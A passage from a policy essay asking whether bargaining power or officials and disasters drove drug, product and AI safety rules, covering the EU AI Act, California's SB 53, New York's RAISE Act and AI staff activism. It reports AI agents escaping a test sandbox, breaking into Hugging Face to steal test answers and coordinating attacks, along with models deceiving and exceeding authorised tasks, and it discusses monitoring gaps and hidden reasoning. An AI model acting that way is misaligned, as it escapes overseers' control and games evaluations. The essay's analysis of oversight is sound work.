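In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues instead that the FDA built its own power because doctors, scientists, politicians and companies came to see it as competent and protective. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide made that reputation widely known, and attacking the agency became politically risky. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book in *Reason*, describes how officials used such opportunities to extend their influence, above all through their ability to keep new drugs off the market.

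That veto is a form of bargaining power. A company without approval has no sales, so its outside option, in Nash's terms, is worth close to nothing. It will also need the same officials' goodwill for its next drug. In effect, Congress gave the FDA the leverage that patients could not organise to get for themselves. But the agency can misuse that leverage. Officials are blamed when a drug they approved kills people, but seldom when patients die waiting for a drug that would have helped, so concern for their reputation may make them too cautious.

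Injured people could also enforce safety by suing under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. In 1916 New York's highest court let a motorist sue Buick over a collapsed wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer, and in 1963 California's supreme court stopped requiring proof that the manufacturer had been careless. Victims sue for their own compensation, which removes the free-rider problem, and paying lawyers a share of the award removes much of the expense.

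Lawsuits could cost a company more than government fines. By October 1938 Massengill had paid over $150,000 to the families of the Elixir victims, compared with a fine of $16,800, according to WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, which cites Time. But the families received only about $1,400 for each death, and the payments came after the poisoning.

Victims also need evidence to sue, but letting them use what witnesses tell investigators can make it harder to find out what went wrong. In one crash, investigators learned the cause only because a friend of the dead pilot told them in confidence that both men had been drinking. Senator Hiram Bingham argued that the friend would have kept quiet if he had expected a lawsuit. The compromise of 1934 made investigators' findings public but barred families from using them in court. Governments that want AI developers to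 report accidents candidly will have to decide whether victims can use the reports in court.

### Does bargaining power explain these cases?

Lawsuits fit the definition of bargaining power best. A victim can impose costs on a company that refuses to settle, and a lawyer's fee arrangement helps the victim hold out. But lawsuits mostly enforced the duty to take care, and these statutes did not come from victims threatening to sue. Air passengers also had some leverage and deserve part of the credit for the 1926 act, although they never negotiated with anyone. Bargaining power does not explain the drug laws or the car safety act. Patients did not know that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous, so they had no reason to refuse to buy it.

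Politicians' fear of losing votes may have been necessary for these laws without being the main reason Congress passed them when it did. A defender of the claim could reasonably extend it to include this fear, since Donnelly's account of the 1970 workplace safety act also depends on President Johnson's need for working-class votes. But the fear of losing votes cannot explain the timing, because Americans had the vote throughout the five years when the first drug bill was stuck and in the weeks when Kefauver's opponents were gutting the second. How much voters knew and cared did change, and that depended on disasters, officials and reporters.

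If public outrage also counted as bargaining power, hardly any safety law could be evidence against the claim, because some public anger precedes most of them. Disasters and policy entrepreneurs would also no longer be rival explanations. Culpepper's argument is more useful because it can be tested, and it would be weakened if companies regularly won unpopular fights in full public view.

His argument also implies a different strategy from the bargaining claim. A group that believed it would look for a reporter before recruiting members. It would also need some way to keep the rule in force once the reporter had moved on, such as an agency with a veto or a right to sue. It could not assume that an attentive public would take its side, because the voters who got rid of the interlock were paying close attention.

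## Who got today's AI safety rules adopted, and who enforces them?

Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 after medicines had killed or maimed people, but the main AI safety laws came before any comparable disaster. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. California's legislature passed a law on catastrophic AI risks in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Officials and individual legislators initiated both laws, and companies then strongly influenced how strict they became.

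### The EU's AI Act

The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act regulated AI mainly by how people use it, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and now power most chatbots. Lawmakers added these after ChatGPT's release, although France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Developers of the most capable models must now assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*).

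The draft is evidence against the claim that affected groups' bargaining power was the main cause, because unelected officials proposed it before AI was a mass concern. The general-purpose duties are weaker evidence because ChatGPT had made AI a public issue by then, although public attention does not necessarily give any affected group leverage.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them as one of its "targeted simplification measures", according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, businesses had worried about the August date because the technical standards and guidelines they needed were not ready. A coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to drop the plan, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news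 site. Parliament approved the plan by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. The duties will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The coalition was large and organised, but it had no evident way to penalise the Commission or companies over the postponement. The people it spoke for may not know they have a grievance. Finance Watch, a campaign group, warned that someone refused a loan by a biased model might never find out why.

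The postponement mainly relieved companies that build or use AI applications, and left the duties of general-purpose developers in place. Relieving the developers instead might have been worse for safety. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model, built with the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, in which a developer and a deployer that adapts its AI for a particular market each choose how much to spend on safety. If a weak rule binds only the deployer, the developer can cut its spending by more than the deployer adds, making the product less safe than it would be with no rule. When suitable rules bind both, each can invest knowing that the other must too. The model does not measure the effects of any real law, but it suggests that groups that can bargain only with deployers could make products less safe by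 winning weak rules.

### Who writes the technical standards

The AI Act states its duties for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, writes most of these standards.

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, examined the committee's membership. Of the 143 members it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total (Euronews, 2025). Civil society representatives made up 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each. The European Commission (2025) responded that inclusiveness was a priority and that several of its officials were following the work. The group later complained to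 the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into how the Commission keeps the process transparent.

Olson's theory predicts this membership, because a company has far more at stake in a standard than any one consumer does. Consumer representatives have needed outside money to take part. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force of nine consumer experts funded by a foundation grant.

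The number of seats companies held does not show how they used them. Engineers who build AI systems also know things about testing that a standards committee needs. The clearest consequence so far is that the standards were late, and businesses used the delay to argue for postponing the high-risk duties. The membership figures do not show that anyone delayed the standards on purpose.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

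In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to be able to shut them down completely, hire outside auditors and keep any model that posed an unreasonable risk off the market. If a model caused serious harm, its developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

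More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures signed a letter supporting the bill, including Fran Drescher, president of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers also supported it, while Meta, OpenAI and the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the dangers "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. Nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill in a YouGov poll cited by Fortune (2024).

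Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a "false sense of security". Earlier that month, he had told the Los Angeles Times that with bills like this one, "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

The veto fits the bargaining claim quite well. SAG-AFTRA had gone on strike against film studios a year earlier, but its members did not work for OpenAI or Meta, and a letter from film stars posed no threat to either company. *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the union issued a statement after the veto calling safety regulation urgent. The veto fits less well with Culpepper's theory that business loses when the public is watching. The bill drew so much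 attention that Newsom said it had "created its own weather system", yet the companies still won. However, most people who tell a pollster they support a bill will not change their vote over it.

Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts to propose a framework, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on some of their recommendations. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who manage these risks if they report serious dangers.

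Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and its supporters included California's main union federation and the developer Anthropic. Business associations opposed it or demanded amendments. The committee's analysis lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

- They removed compulsory independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
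- They withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors, who include outside testers.
- They narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

This is close to what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. A legislator and a few small organisations persisted after a defeat and won a law for a public that had not organised. The audits were dropped despite the unions' support.

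Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence that some firms want rules. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did, and that without a law, competition could tempt them to "dial back" their safety programmes. In the same letter, it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its support for a law requiring roughly what it already did doesn't show that it would accept an expensive one. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposing compulsory outside testing for four kinds of danger and a government power to block releases, modelled on aviation regulation. These rules could cost Anthropic a great deal, although they would bind its competitors too.

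### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

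Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reports that the final version of the act cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the March 2026 amendments brought most of the act into line with SB 53.

The industry did not get everything it wanted. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and let its financial regulator write further rules. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that Hochul also signed the act a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

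| Rule | In force | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | As amended, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |

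The American fines, such as the $1 million penalty in the earlier example, are probably too small to deter a large developer on their own. A European fine on a developer with €10 billion in turnover could reach €300 million. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

SB 53 gives only whistleblowers a right to sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Everyone else has to persuade the attorney general to act, so affected groups cannot make up for the small fines by suing under the law.

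### Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had published their own safety frameworks before SB 53 passed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies twice a year, recently warned that many developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments, KQED reports.

SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so at least three times that year. The Romanian outlet Capital describes the accusation in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which follows a report in Fortune. In May OpenAI had published a framework committing it to rate each new model's risk from one to three in each of four categories, including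 loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which it said was still the basis of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no separate category for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July.

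The dispute shows how an outside group with no bargaining power can help enforce a rule. The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's published documents, but it could not impose a fine and could check only whether OpenAI had kept the promises it chose to make. A law that holds developers to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less next time.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local's account of an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, about 1,200 agents found a message board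 that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

A California emergency official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report under SB 53, the state's new law. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the attack met all of these conditions. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

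Legislators had narrowed some of SB 53's categories to cases of actual harm while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents. The companies' influence over the law's wording in 2025 may therefore have determined what the state could demand in 2026. Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the attack, although he wrote that bill and was running for Congress at the time.

Much of what the public learned came from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to let in. Mission Local reports that these investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The attack evidently changed what OpenAI was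 willing to support in public, though a monitoring rule would also make its competitors pay for precautions that OpenAI now had to take anyway.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for compulsory independent testing, Fortune (2026) reported. By early December, Congress had passed neither that requirement nor a comprehensive AI law.

### California's lawsuit

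State attorneys general acted faster than legislators because they could use existing laws. In August, fifteen of them demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

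California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, issued a subpoena and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The suit relies on a general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that endangers a community. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled yet.

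International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, but the total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement to the public as a separate violation. OpenAI would have more to lose if a judge ordered it to change how it develops models or to give up profits from the conduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users.

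The break-in and Bonta's legal powers explain the lawsuit better than pressure from organised groups does. In May, before the break-in, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to reopen the agreement that had let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But the lawsuit concerns unsafe testing, not the restructuring, and Bonta began investigating only after the break-in.

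California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general cited warnings from insiders in a letter urging Congress to regulate AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents. Bonta needs help from people inside the company, and his office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

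### The Commission's planned investigations

The Commission also took official action after an incident. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened a panel of scientific experts. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, on the panel's advice, the Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. Both replied by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal investigations in December or January.

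The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that this exemption covers testing but ends once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts reject that reading, the Commission's large fines will not deter careless testing. Foreign governments can also have leverage over enforcement. The investigations could provoke the United States, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

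### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI also restricted itself. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, having judged that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks unaided. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

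Later that September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

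This is one of the best cases against the claim. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and gave up a planned release, and there is no public record of an outsider ordering it to do so. But managers also had other reasons to shelve the model. Business customers are unlikely to want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. By then OpenAI also faced Bonta's investigation and demands from fifteen other attorneys general, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for slower development.

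### Restrictions on national security grounds

The US government can restrict a model without a safety law. Fast Company Middle East reports that in June 2026 the government, citing national security and cybersecurity, required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone.

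No union or users' group appears to have demanded the order. Officials saw a danger and had the power to act on it. The case counts against the view that only organised workers can restrain AI companies, and it resembles the FDA's veto over new drugs more than a negotiated settlement. It is limited evidence about safety standards in general, because the order controlled who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to make them safer.

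### Was public pressure behind these decisions?

A defender of the bargaining claim can answer that officials and managers consider how the public might react. Bonta holds elected office, and OpenAI's managers may have expected lawsuits, resignations or stricter laws if another model escaped. As Nash's example showed, the lack of an open threat does little to disprove the claim.

The reply is weakest for the Commission's 2021 draft, because the officials who wrote it were unelected and few voters were thinking about AI. For OpenAI it is plausible but untested. To support it, someone would have to show who could have penalized the decision-makers and how, and that the decision-makers took this possibility into account.

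Internal records would be the most direct evidence, and California's lawsuit may bring some into court. If managers mainly discussed the danger the test results showed to customers or the public, that would suggest they acted on their own judgement, whereas discussion of the attorneys general or the risk of losing staff would suggest they acted under pressure.

Another test is whether OpenAI had released models with equally bad alignment results before July 2026. If it had, something that happened that summer probably changed its decision, although the break-in itself could have alarmed managers as much as the reaction to it did. It may be possible to tell which mattered once the news coverage fades. Managers who were responding to pressure would likely relax the stricter standard then, unless a court order or a new law had made it binding, whereas those who had learned from the break-in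 would likely keep it.

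## Can employees of AI companies make their employers adopt safety standards?

AI researchers can hurt their employers by leaving, which gives them more leverage than almost anyone else AI puts at risk. They have helped reverse several company decisions, though few concerned safety standards. When companies made promises about safety, managers decided what to promise and, later, how much of it to deliver.

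### Why researchers are hard to replace

Very few people can train the most capable models, and frontier developers need them. In 2025, competition for them pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. In January 2026, two co-founders of the startup Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI, and the coding company Cursor reportedly won over an intern with a $20 million package. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, were unsure whether such pay reflects what a few people are worth or a bubble in company valuations. Either way, the high cost of replacing researchers gives companies a strong reason to keep the ones they have. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain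 the best researchers.

Employees also have inside knowledge. They may know which tests a company skipped or what kind of model it plans to build next. People tend to believe them because they are criticising the company that pays them.

These advantages belong mainly to a small group. A developer can replace a recruiter or a junior engineer much more easily than it can replace someone who has trained a frontier model.

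### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

The greatest show of staff power at an AI company was over who should run it, not over a safety standard. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, 738 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He was back in less than a week, and most of the directors left.

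The employees' threat to leave was believable because they would have lost little by leaving, and OpenAI would have had hardly any staff left. Joining the threat also became safer as more people signed, since the company could not punish nearly everyone. But the employees used their power to remove directors whose job was to supervise the chief executive, which may have made OpenAI less accountable.

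Many employees who worked on safety left soon afterwards. Windows Central's *Sam Altman might be one of the last original founders remaining* (2024) reports that by August 2024 OpenAI had lost its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said he had clashed with management because it put "shiny products" ahead of safety. His colleagues did not threaten a second mass departure over that complaint.

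### Petitions against military contracts

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is still the best-known victory for AI employees. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), roughly 4,000 people signed a petition against the project, and several resigned. But in February 2025, Google removed the pledge to avoid weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing global competition for AI leadership.

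A larger dispute began in February 2026, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that can kill without a human operator. The Pentagon had accepted both restrictions in July 2025, when it signed a contract worth up to $200 million, Futurism reports. Anthropic refused to drop them. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Amodei sued over the label, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026).

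In a letter quoted by Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to refuse similar demands. They argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." More than 200 people, some anonymously, had signed by the evening before the Pentagon's deadline, and nearly 900 had by early March, Fortune (2026) reported.

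For about a day, the letter seemed to be working. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to enforce the same limits as Anthropic, for example by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used its models. But according to Hvylya, which cites The Atlantic, Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon, and he announced a deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

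In April Google signed its own classified agreement hours after more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked it not to. According to IBTimes UK, the contract rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but does not let Google "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google therefore has a version of the limits its staff wanted but little means of enforcing them. The employees had predicted this problem, writing that the only way to guarantee that Google would not be associated with such harms was to refuse all classified work.

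The government had more leverage over the companies than the petitioners did. It could cancel contracts and, by calling a company a supply chain risk, frighten away other customers. The petitioners made no threats, and at Google they were about 0.3% of nearly 200,000 employees. Other developers were willing to take the work, so refusing it would have cost Google money without stopping the Pentagon.

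Anthropic held out, but its chief executive made that decision himself, so the case shows little about what staff can get from unwilling managers. Staff may have made it harder for him to back down. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which fits Belfield's description of employees as veto players.

Some DeepMind staff have since resigned. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes two researchers' departures and cites a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to leave.

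The union campaign at DeepMind's UK offices is an attempt to back the same demands with a real threat. The 98% vote for recognition shows that the union's members are united, but not how many of their colleagues would strike. British law also protects strikes mainly when they concern matters such as pay, working conditions or dismissals, so staff who walked out over a military contract might have to rely on being hard to replace.

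### Political spending at OpenAI

Employees had more success with a demand that cost OpenAI itself nothing. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes tight restrictions on AI. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's links to the group at a tense meeting in May 2026 (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

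On 1 June OpenAI published a statement saying that it had never donated to a super PAC and that employees who gave money or advice to political groups spoke only for themselves. Some staff were pleased. Transformer pointed out that the statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on the group's creation.

The Center for Political Accountability (2026) lists donations of $5,000 each from several researchers to Guardrails, a group formed to counter Leading the Future. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also donated about $220,000 to three candidates, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. These sums were small compared with the nearly $76 million Leading the Future had raised.

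In September the Brockmans backed out of giving the group another $25 million. Brockman said it had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence of staff influence, because he described a problem inside the company. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) also credits the employees with the reversal. But the group was still spending millions in late October to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

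OpenAI's lobbying also changed. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California that would require independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move the company away from resisting regulation. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI based its positions on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources also said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three explanations could be partly true, but only the employees' account of their own influence supports the claim about bargaining power.

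### From a resignation to a promise

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but asked nothing of their employers. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so staff were hardly confronting management.

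The statement may still have made later action easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An employee who wants to slow down may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a public list of names removes that fear.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Several people still at Anthropic publicly supported him, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026).

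Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. In it, he committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation hastened the promise, but it does not show that staff leverage produced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two other reasons: AI has begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in also influenced Coxon, who said that METR's report on it had been a shock, so it may have caused both the resignation and the promise. By then, senators from both parties were also calling for investigations.

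The promise also differed from the pause that some employees had asked for, according to The Irish Times. Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting model training, and offered evaluators as the first step. An outside team that can verify a company's claims may well be worth more than a short pause, but managers chose which to offer.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the final terms, which gave METR considerable freedom. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Faculty, have more limited access.

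OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic, drawing on CNA, Mowshowitz and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

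| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and pre-approved employees |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No access to internal Slack messages; must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with other employees |
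| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The limits on conversations matter because employees often know about problems that a company's records don't show. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

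Early results suggest that giving evaluators access is useful even when they cannot punish anyone. According to METR, one of its employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

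Companies can still keep important evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did before late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

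On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, gives both sides' accounts.

The three had argued against new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Current models write out many of their intermediate steps, and researchers read these to find out why a model misbehaved. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people could no longer inspect. Balesni says he got OpenAI's permission before discussing the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and that he shared no company secrets.

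On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to the press and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on the app Signal, some of which had been set to disappear.

OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It also says using Signal was against its rules but was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She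 says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to it nearly a year earlier and had opened one sensitive message by mistake. Greenblatt denies being the source.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may make violations harder to detect. Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. Such fear could remove most of the deterrent that informants provided in the earlier example of a skipped test.

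The dismissals also show that the bargaining power employees get from being hard to replace is limited. OpenAI could manage without these three, although it could not have run without the 738 people who threatened to leave in 2023.

### Do recruits push companies to copy good practices?

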